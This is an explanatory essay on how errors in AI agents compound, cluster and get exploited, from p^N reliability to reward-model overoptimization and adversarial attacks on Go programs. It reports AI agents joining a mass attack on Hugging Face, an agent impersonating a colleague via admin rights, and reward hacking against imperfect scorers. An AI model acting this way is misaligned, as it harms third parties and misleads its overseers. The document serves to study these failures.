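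AI agents can also influence one another's actions. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined in.

Suppose an AI agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs on average. If 1,200 agents run at the same time and their errors are independent, about one will misbehave each time, and more than ten almost never will. If a fault affects every agent at once, the average is the same, but all 1,200 misbehave about once in 1,000 times and none do the rest of the time. A test that reports only the average rate would give the same result in both cases.

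The agents in the Hugging Face attack also exchanged messages, so METR's count could reflect a shared tendency, the influence of some agents on others, or both. Cutting the agents off from one another would stop them from spreading a bad decision, but it would not remove any tendency they share.

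## Errors that lead to further errors

To settle a benefits claim, an AI system may have to identify the claimant, find her employer's records, work out her monthly income and apply the housing rules. A mistake at any of these steps can make the payment wrong.

If each of N steps is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

p^N

At p = 99%, this falls below one half at 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

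| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all right | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right | Steps until the chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 |

In the model, one error does not make another more likely. Long tasks fail more often only because they offer more chances to fail, though people often call this "compounding".

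In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. If a system gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p). Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes the tasks it can complete about ten times longer. Gains that look tiny on single-step tests may matter a great deal on long tasks.

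### LeCun's argument

In a debate in 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the formula to argue against language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a fixed chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, a long answer will almost certainly be wrong. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that each new token depends on the ones before it.

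With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Models now routinely write that much while working on a maths problem and still reach the right answer, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be false.

Sinha and colleagues identify two assumptions. The first is that each step has the same accuracy, whatever happened before. The second is that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. The second can fail because a model that writes a wrong line of algebra can notice that the result makes no sense and go back. The first can fail because an early mistake may make later mistakes more likely, and an early success may make them less likely.

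*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model", meaning a baseline to compare real results with. The survey finds no general theory that could replace this assumption.

### Copying an expert

The best-known mathematical result on errors that lead to further errors comes from *imitation learning*, in which a system learns by copying an expert. Suppose a system learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. The good driver stays on the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back onto it. If the system drifts onto the verge, it has no example to copy and may make worse errors.

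Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much this can cost in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let ε be the system's error rate in situations the expert encounters, and let each wrong step cost 1. Over T steps, the chance of leaving the expert's path is at most Tε. In the worst case the system gets every later step wrong, at a cost of up to T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

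T × Tε = T²ε

Suppose the chance of a mistake at each step, ε, is 0.1% until the first mistake, and every step after that is wrong. A task of 100 steps then contains about 5 wrong steps on average, and one of 200 steps contains about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If the errors were independent, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011. Their method, DAgger, lets the system drive, asks the expert what he would have done in the situations the system got into, and trains the system again with those answers added. The system learns how to get back onto the road as well as how to stay on it. The extra cost then grows roughly as

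u × Tε

where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the task. In a racing game, a system that only copied recordings kept falling off the track even with more recordings, while one trained with DAgger eventually stopped falling off.

Learning to recover from mistakes helps only when they can be undone. If even the expert can't undo a mistake quickly, u may be as large as T, and the error bound again grows with the square of T.

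Later work shows that, even with copying alone, the total error need not grow with the square of the run's length, T. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), considered training that maximises the probability the system gives to whole recorded runs. If the system can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance δ of departing from the expert anywhere in a run depends on the number of recordings and not on T. The total error is then at most Tδ, which grows in proportion to T.

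So the square is the worst case for a given error rate per step, and good training can avoid it. But an agency that trains a system on officials' past files may not meet the conditions for the better result. Officials sometimes rely on things they learned in conversation, so their decisions can't always be predicted from the files alone. The files of careful officials also contain few examples of how to proceed after linking a claimant to the wrong employer.

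### Models that see their own mistakes

A language model's input usually includes its own earlier answers, which may affect its next one. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

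Almost all the models got the first addition right nearly every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. They then checked each model's update to the total at turn 100, and counted it as correct if the model had added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

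The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A model that has learned to continue a text plausibly may continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake. Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, differences in task difficulty cannot explain the result.

Larger models coped better with a long history, but errors in it still affected them. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards correct results, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. They also reason afresh at each turn and don't seem to refer to their previous answers. For models without such reasoning, deleting the earlier history reduced the effect of earlier errors, while asking the model to check its work did not fully remove it.

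The experiment used 2025 models and simple addition, and the researchers say the effect is a property of current models that further training might change. It suggests that an agency recalculating a payment each month should take the simple precaution of having the system start from the claimant's documents, without access to last month's calculation. This also protects against a more ordinary problem, since even a perfectly reliable calculator gives a wrong answer if last month's wrong figure is one of its inputs.

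### Errors that occur in clusters

In realistic tasks, wrong steps tend to follow other wrong steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which AI agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. The software and computer runs had labels marking every step as right or wrong.

| | Next step wrong after a right step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
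|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The next step is about eleven to fourteen times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a right one, but part of this difference could arise without one error causing another. Suppose agents get 1% of steps wrong in nine runs out of ten and 41% wrong in the tenth, because that task is harder, and errors within each run are independent. The next step would then be wrong 3.5% of the time after a right step and 34% of the time after a wrong one.

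Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about most of the evidence in this field, because nobody assigns errors to runs at random. They consider the altered histories in Sinha's experiment much closer to a proper test. Rahman and colleagues have other evidence that errors spread. When AI judges sorted the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones, the share of new ones fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. But two judges agreed only moderately.

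*World Model Science* (2026) also found that independent errors at the right average rate produced too little clustering and too few large bursts. A two-state model, in which an error tends to persist, came closer to what the researchers observed.

### Why clustering can help a long task succeed

For a given error rate, a run is more likely to contain no mistakes if the errors are clustered. Suppose 1% of all steps are wrong. If the errors are independent, 37% of 100-step runs contain none. If they instead occur in bursts that last ten steps on average, there are only about a tenth as many bursts as wrong steps, and a run that starts correctly has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error.

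By contrast, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and inferred that errors are positively correlated across steps. The paper says this correlation makes failure exponentially more likely. That cannot be true in general, because its formula gives probabilities above 100% for long enough tasks. If the share of wrong steps is fixed, clustering the errors leaves more runs with none. Reliability can fall faster than in the simple model only if the *first* mistake becomes more likely as the task goes on, perhaps because the AI has more text to keep track of.

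Results from another test differ from the simple model in the opposite direction, with more chains succeeding than it predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models office-style jobs that required a series of requests to software services. The models succeeded on 93% of individual subtasks. If twenty independent subtasks each succeeded that often, about 23% of twenty-subtask chains would succeed, but the models completed 61% of them, or 74% excluding a group of chains that no model ever passed. The observed rate was also 33 percentage points higher than the product of the success rates of the actual subtasks in each chain.

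Clustering may explain some of that gap, but the chains also did not require every subtask to be right. The grading covered only the final answer, the final state of the system, and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. On the chains that at least one model could pass, 77% of failed runs left the system in the correct state and failed only when delivering the answer, so accumulated mistakes cannot explain those failures.

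Anyone who estimates a system's overall accuracy by multiplying the accuracies of its steps needs to know which steps must be right for the final decision to be right. If an agency's system looks up a claimant's phone number incorrectly, the payment can still be correct.

### The recovery rate

A simple model with two states shows how much correction matters. At each step, a correct process goes wrong with probability ε, and a process that has gone wrong returns to the correct state with probability r, the *recovery rate*. Let x be the share of processes in error. In the long run, as many go wrong as return, so

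(1 − x) × ε = x × r, which gives x = ε / (ε + r)

If ε is 1% and r is 10%, x is 9%. If r is only 0.1%, x is 91%, although the system makes new mistakes at the same rate.

Suppose the agency makes 10 million payments a year, one to each household every month, and carries each household's record over from month to month. All the records start out correct, and each month 1% of the correct ones go wrong.

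| Recovery rate per month | Records wrong after 1 month | After 1 year | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 35% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 44% | 91% |

After a month, all three systems look 99% accurate. After a year, an auditor could still barely tell the second from the third. In the long run, the first makes about 900,000 wrong payments a year and the third about 9.1 million. Errors last ten months on average in the first system, which has a recovery rate of 10%, and about 83 years in the third, which has a rate of 0.1%.

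The long-run share of wrong records depends only on the ratio of ε to r, so halving the error rate has the same effect as doubling the recovery rate. With a recovery rate of 0.1%, halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% would still leave 83% of records wrong. Keeping the error rate at 1% but raising the recovery rate to 10% would reduce the share to 9%.

Persistent errors matter much less for the total if their direction varies randomly between households. In the earlier calculation, independent errors of €50 per payment produced a typical net error of €158,000 a year. If each of the roughly 833,000 households had the same €50 error in all twelve months, independently of other households, the typical net error would be about €548,000. The ministry would hardly notice the difference. But a household paid too little would be €600 short over the year, because no overpayments would offset the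 underpayments.

The model leaves out errors that end the process for good, from which no recovery rate can bring it back.

### What counts as recovery

The two-state model gives misleadingly good results when applied to the figures from Rahman and colleagues. In software engineering, agents followed a wrong step with a right one 59.6% of the time. If that were the recovery rate, agents would be in error for only about 5% of their steps, and a typical burst of errors would last fewer than two steps.

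In 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never solved the task. A step can be sensible in itself but build on an earlier false belief. In the failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct 84.1% of the time, so the researchers counted a run as recovered only if it solved the task.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, which would have been reasonable if it had asked the right person.

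Whether agents recovered depended heavily on the feedback they got. In software engineering, agents missed the mistake in 76% of cases when relying on their own reasoning, but they still solved 72% of the tasks because a failing test or an error message showed that something was wrong. Agents using a computer usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks, because nothing confirmed whether a fix had worked. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival setting, found a similar contrast. Most agents eventually dealt with errors that the software reported, often after much trial and error, but they tended to skip steps when nothing prompted them.

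A benefits system gets little automatic feedback on whether its decisions are correct. The software can report an error if a claim form lacks a date of birth, but no error appears when it applies the wrong housing rule and pays €40 too little. The claimant may not know that the amount is wrong.

AI agents often fail to act on evidence of a mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found evidence contradicting the original error in 72% of them. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. An agent or tool detected a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

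These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because the researchers selected runs that had failed. Successful corrections would mostly be in the runs they left out. An AI system did the classification, and the researchers have not yet had people check a sample. The study is more useful for what it suggests about repairs. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have made the same error again.

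Averages can also hide two very different kinds of run. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a long time. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misunderstood something, went into a downward spiral and rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model running out of room for its history. If the agency's AI behaved like this, 95% of households might have almost perfect records while the records of the other 5% grew steadily worse.

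### A million steps without a mistake

A system can also stop errors before they affect the next step, rather than recover from them afterwards. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

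At an accuracy of 99.8% per move, the simple model puts the chance of success at practically zero, since one would expect about 2,100 mistakes. The researchers therefore asked a language model for each move several times, and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. If all wrong answers agree and the errors are independent, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

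| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at p = 99.8% | Expected wrong moves in the whole task | Chance of no wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 0.2% | 2,100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 4 in a million | 4 | about 1.5% |
| 3 votes | 8 in a billion | 0.008 | about 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong move about 500 times rarer, while the number of model calls grows much more slowly. A lead of three requires at least three calls per move, or a little over three million in all.

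Wang and colleagues attribute the result to splitting the task into small steps, checking for errors at each step, and voting. Each call received only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, so it could not pick up mistakes from a long history, as happened in Sinha's experiment. The researchers also discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

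Voting needs independent errors, so a single position that the model consistently got wrong could have ruined the whole attempt. The puzzle was also unusually suitable because the researchers knew a correct method and supplied it, every position contained all the information needed for the next move, and two answers were either identical or not, which made them easy to compare.

Some of the agency's work also follows a known rule, such as converting a weekly wage into a monthly one, although ordinary software would do that more cheaply. Deciding whether two people who share a flat live as a couple is different, because no agreed procedure breaks the question into tiny steps. And since the Hanoi run contained no errors, it doesn't show that the system could have recovered from one.

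### What task-length measurements imply

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. An AI system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer time horizons.

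These horizons imply a rate of *fatal* errors, meaning errors that the system doesn't repair. If each minute of human work is one step in the simple model, a horizon of 3.5 minutes corresponds to a fatal error rate of 18% per minute, and a horizon of 16 hours (960 minutes) corresponds to 0.07%.

The measurements do not show how the fatal error rate fell so far. A system with a 16-hour horizon might make hardly any mistakes, or it might make a mistake in 1% of its steps and repair 93% of those mistakes, which gives the same rate. To tell which, researchers would have to examine the runs step by step, as Rahman and colleagues did. Either way, the measurements are strong evidence against the idea, suggested by LeCun's argument, that language models inevitably fail on long tasks.

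The way success declines with task length is no more conclusive. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) is 32% of the length it completes half the time (its 50% horizon). In METR's original measurements from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was about 15, so a constant rate roughly fits. But a system that made many mistakes and repaired a constant share of them would also be expected to have a constant rate of fatal errors.

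A 50% horizon is of limited use to a benefits agency, which can't accept errors in half its claims. If the simple model held, a system with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes, though this is a rough extrapolation. METR's tasks are mostly about software, where tests and error messages help a system recover from mistakes, so benefit claims of the same length may be harder to get right.

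### Feedback through data

Errors can also spread from one decision to another through the data an organisation collects. Predictive policing software, for example, uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crime where they patrol, and what they find goes into the records that determine the next patrols.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this process with an urn. Suppose a city has two districts, red and blue, and the urn contains balls of both colours. Before each patrol, the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the district of that colour. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

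First suppose that the two districts have equal crime rates, but that heavier policing in the past has left 15 red balls and 5 blue ones. Red gets 75% of the patrols, so it also gets 75% of the new balls on average. If the first patrol finds a crime, the expected share of red balls afterwards is

(15 + 0.75) / 21 = 75%

The share would vary by chance, but nothing would pull it towards 50%. After thousands of patrols, the police would have a large amount of data that seemed to confirm the original imbalance.

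If the crime rates differ, the process exaggerates the difference. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 40% of the time in the red district and 20% of the time in the blue one. A fair division in proportion to crime would send two thirds of patrols to the red district. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and we ignore chance, its contents change as follows.

| Patrols so far | Red balls | Blue balls | Share of patrols sent to red |
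|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 125 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 2,925 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| 23,925 | 9,000 | 300 | 97% |

The share passes the correct value after 125 patrols and keeps rising towards 100%. More data makes the answer worse, because red has more crime per patrol and also receives more patrols.

Residents' crime reports can reduce the distortion, since they don't depend on where the police are, but Ensign and colleagues found that they cannot remove it completely while the records also include crimes that patrols discover. Their solution is to give a discovery less weight if the police were likely to be in that district anyway. In the urn, they add a ball for a crime found in the red district with a probability equal to the share of *blue* balls, and the reverse for the blue district. Extra patrols then no longer give the red district an advantage, and the share of red balls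 settles at two thirds.

The urn is a simplified model, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is in any real city. Actual police forces also respond to emergency calls, political pressure and officers' judgement.

The same loop could arise at the benefits agency if its AI chose which claims to investigate and then learned from the results. Suppose the agency has investigated students more than pensioners. As in the Dutch childcare benefits example, it will have found more mistakes among students, even if both groups make them equally often. If the AI treats claims that nobody investigated as correct, it will conclude that students make more mistakes and continue to investigate them more. To avoid this, the agency would have to investigate some claims at random, or correct for how likely it was to investigate each one.

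## Errors that are sought out rather than met by chance

The square-root law assumes that the cases a system receives do not depend on its mistakes. That assumption fails when the system chooses among options by its own estimates, because it will tend to choose one it has overrated. It also fails when people find out which of its mistakes benefit them.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

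Suppose a ministry has money for one of 100 projects and asks an AI system to estimate the net benefit of each. The true net benefit of every project is €100 million. Each estimate is unbiased, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of €30 million. The ministry funds the project with the highest estimate.

About half the estimates are too high, and the highest of the 100 is almost certain to be one of them. Let F(v) be the chance that a single estimate is below v. The chance that all 100 are below v is

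F(v)^100

This equals one half when F(v) is 99.3%, which puts v at 2.46 standard deviations above the average. The mean of the highest estimate is slightly higher, at 2.51 standard deviations, or €75 million, above the average. So the ministry expects about €175 million and gets €100 million.

| Equally good projects | Average overestimate of the chosen one | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
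| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations | €25 million |
| 10 | 1.54 | €46 million |
| 100 | 2.51 | €75 million |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | €97 million |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof for options of any value. Let c be the chosen project and b the one that is truly best. Then

estimate(c) − value(c) ≥ estimate(c) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b)

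The first step holds because no project is worth more than b, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The last difference averages zero because the estimate for b is unbiased and nobody picked b for its estimate. The average overestimate of c is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero whenever errors can change which project is chosen.

Picking the project with the highest estimate leads to the largest overestimate when all the projects are equally good. If their true values also vary, with a standard deviation of €30 million around a mean of €100 million, a high estimate partly reflects a higher true value.

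| Typical error of an estimate | Estimate for the chosen project | Its true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 million | €184 million | €167 million | €17 million |
| €30 million | €206 million | €153 million | €53 million |
| €45 million | €236 million | €142 million | €94 million |

Better estimates reduce the optimizer's curse, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose values lie one standard deviation apart, their correction (2007) raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

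The ministry was still right to pick the highest estimate. With typical errors of €30 million, it got a project worth €153 million, compared with €100 million for one chosen at random. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the decision may be perfectly good, and the mistake lies in believing the estimate that came with it. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate the problem of choosing the wrong option from that of overestimating the chosen one. In their simulations of experiments, uncorrected estimates worked well for choosing an option, but the best way to predict how that option would perform depended on how much the options differed. In the ministry's case, perfect estimates would have found a project worth €175 million on average, so it loses €22 million by sometimes choosing the wrong one. It also overestimates the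 project it chooses by €53 million.

Errors shared by all the estimates badly distort the benefits agency's total, but they matter less here. If every estimate relies on the same forecast of steel prices, a mistake in the forecast may raise or lower all 100 together without changing their order.

Public projects tend to cost more and deliver less than forecast. Earlier researchers blamed developers for misrepresenting their plans. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that selection alone can produce this pattern, even if every forecast is unbiased. Developers may still have misrepresented their plans, since that would produce the same pattern. In the paper's examples, which use a database of projects, the selection effect may be substantial, but the ratio of benefits to costs is still useful for choosing projects.

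### Shrinking the estimates

The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average before believing it:

corrected estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

Here w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If both standard deviations are €30 million, w is one half, and the winning estimate of €206 million shrinks to €153 million, which is what the project is worth on average.

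Shrinking can change which project ranks first only if some estimates are more uncertain than others. Suppose the estimate for an unusual tunnel scheme is €200 million, with a typical error of €60 million, and the estimate for an ordinary road is €160 million, with a typical error of €15 million. Shrinking reduces the estimates to €120 million for the tunnel and €148 million for the road, so the ministry should build the road.

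The right value of w is hard to know. Ben-Haim objects that the method needs probability distributions that the decision-maker may be unable to obtain. If the ministry thinks true values vary twice as much as they do, it sets w at 0.8 and still overestimates the winner by €32 million. If it thinks they vary half as much as they do, it underestimates the winner by the same amount. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that such methods are sensitive to the assumed distribution, arguably most of all when someone has selected the results.

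The choice of average matters too. Pulling a tunnel's estimate towards the average for roads makes sense only if tunnels are about as valuable as roads.

A fixed w also gives poor protection against rare, enormous errors. Suppose that in 1% of cases a misplaced decimal point multiplies the estimate by ten. The chance that at least one of the 100 estimates contains such a slip is 63%. The ministry would then fund a project that seems to be worth about €1 billion, or €550 million after shrinking by half. With 1,000 projects to choose from, the chance of a slip exceeds 99.99%, so the ministry will almost certainly pick a project with a misplaced decimal point.

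### When a measure becomes the target

The ministry chose from a fixed list, but an AI system that can generate its own options may find some that its measure of success overrates. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the law with a model that can give three answers to a question, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2%. A score meant to measure quality depends 60% on quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature. If only the third answer has that feature, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

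Score and quality have a correlation of 0.82 over the answers the model ordinarily gives, so a tester would conclude that the score works well, but the answer with the highest score is the worst. The results below are for a system that draws several answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

| Answers drawn | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
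| 5 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The score keeps rising, while quality rises at first and then collapses. Something similar happens with real *reward models*, which are trained on human ratings to score a language model's answers. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a better reward model.

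A benefits agency could cause the same problem by rewarding its system for a low rate of appeals. Correct decisions lead to few appeals, but so do refusal letters that leave claimants unsure how to appeal.

### Heavy-tailed errors in a reward model

Developers usually try to prevent this by penalising the model for departing from the way it behaved before this training. They measure the departure by *KL divergence*, which is larger the more the model's output probabilities have changed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when that penalty is enough. They treat the score as the sum of true value and an error, and find that the answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate.

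Suppose training raises the chance of an output that scores t points to 10/t. This adds about 10 points to the average score, whatever t is. If the original chance of such an output was q, the KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) × ln((10/t) / q)

| | t = 1,000 | t = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail, q = 1/t³ | 0.16 | 0.0003 |
| Light tail, q = e^(−t) | 10 | 10 |

With the light tail, the penalty for gaining the extra 10 points is the same however extreme the output is. With the heavy tail, the penalty almost vanishes as the output becomes more extreme. The model can behave normally 99,999 times in 100,000 and gain the 10 points from one output with an absurdly high score. It could gain 1,000 points, or any other number, in the same way.

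Kwa and his co-authors prove that whenever the score is heavy-tailed with a finite average, some model gets an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. If true value is light-tailed, that model's outputs are worth almost no more than the original's. But they also prove that if value and error are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

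They find a similar contrast for a system that accepts any option scoring above a threshold, which is close to what the ministry did. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, raising the threshold eventually leaves the accepted options no better than average.

The first result shows that such a model exists, but training might never find it. The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two fairly small, openly available reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The search found nothing that would earn a high average reward at a low penalty, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open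 reward models as often roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and its experiments used artificially added heavy tails.

Light tails alone don't explain why Gao and his co-authors saw performance fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the other assumption fails, because outputs with large errors tend to be bad ones. Errors can average zero at every level of true value and still lead to a bad choice. Suppose the ministry's AI judges excellent and terrible projects exactly but makes large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. Nearly all the highest estimates will then belong to mediocre projects. A test for bias would not reveal this problem.

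### Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

So far the system itself has found the errors, but other people can look for them too. The clearest experiments on this come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The attacking program had access to the KataGo neural network's evaluation of any position, but not to the network's internal numbers.

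The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, more than enough for superhuman play. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%. People had used and studied KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not predict how it would do against one trained to beat it.

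The trick was also easy for people to learn. A Go expert on the research team learned it from records of the games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. People have since used it against several other leading programs.

KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training. In one test, the original attacker then won none of 50 games, but after it was trained further, it won 47%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested other defences, each time training a new attacker against the defended program.

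| Defence | Search steps per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trick (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more examples (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first of these attackers found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The others still used rings, in variations that a human can easily learn to handle.

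The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096. Any attack that stayed the same was also easy to block, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But an agency that has fixed every known exploit cannot assume it is safe from new ones, any more than the developers could when their program had just won 50 games out of 50.

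### Claimants who learn which errors pay

Few claimants would set out to cheat, but many rules allow more than one truthful description of a situation, such as an irregular wage or a shared flat. A claimant who hears that one description leads to a higher payment has a reason to use it.

Suppose one pattern of answers makes the benefits agency's AI overpay by €200 and another makes it underpay by €200. Each occurs by chance in one claim in 10,000. Over 10 million payments, the AI makes about 1,000 errors of each kind, and the amounts cancel out. If claimants who receive 1% of the payments learn of the first pattern and use it, the agency overpays by €20 million. The underpayments don't increase to match, because nobody seeks them out. The software has not changed, and about 99% of payments are still right.

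The benefit goes to people who have an adviser or a well-informed friend. If the ministry cut every payment by €2 to make up for the overspending, everyone else would pay for the error.

Whether anyone searches for such errors depends on what the search costs and what it brings in. An error worth g euros per claim, used in m claims a month until the agency fixes it after T months, is worth

g × m × T

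A single claimant would not spend €500,000 searching for an error that yields €200 a month. But a firm of advisers that used the error in 1,000 claims a month could bring in €200,000 a month for its clients, which would cover the cost of the search in two and a half months.

Replacing 1,000 officials with one system makes this kind of search much more worthwhile. An official's quirk affects only the 10,000 payments she handles, and claimants usually can't choose their official. The system handles all 10 million payments the same way, which is fairer to ordinary claimants but also means that an error found once can be exploited in any of them.

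The Go results may overstate the danger, since an attacker can practise against a copy of KataGo for millions of games, while a claimant can't submit millions of trial claims. But the attacker trained against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against one program and 3.5% against another, neither of which it had trained against. People might likewise learn an agency's errors by practising on a public version of the model it uses.

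### Whether stronger systems leave fewer errors to find

A more capable system should make fewer mistakes for an attacker to exploit. In Go, the attacker won less often when KataGo searched more. Each defence also made a successful attack require more resources, so by the formula above, some searches for errors would no longer be worthwhile.

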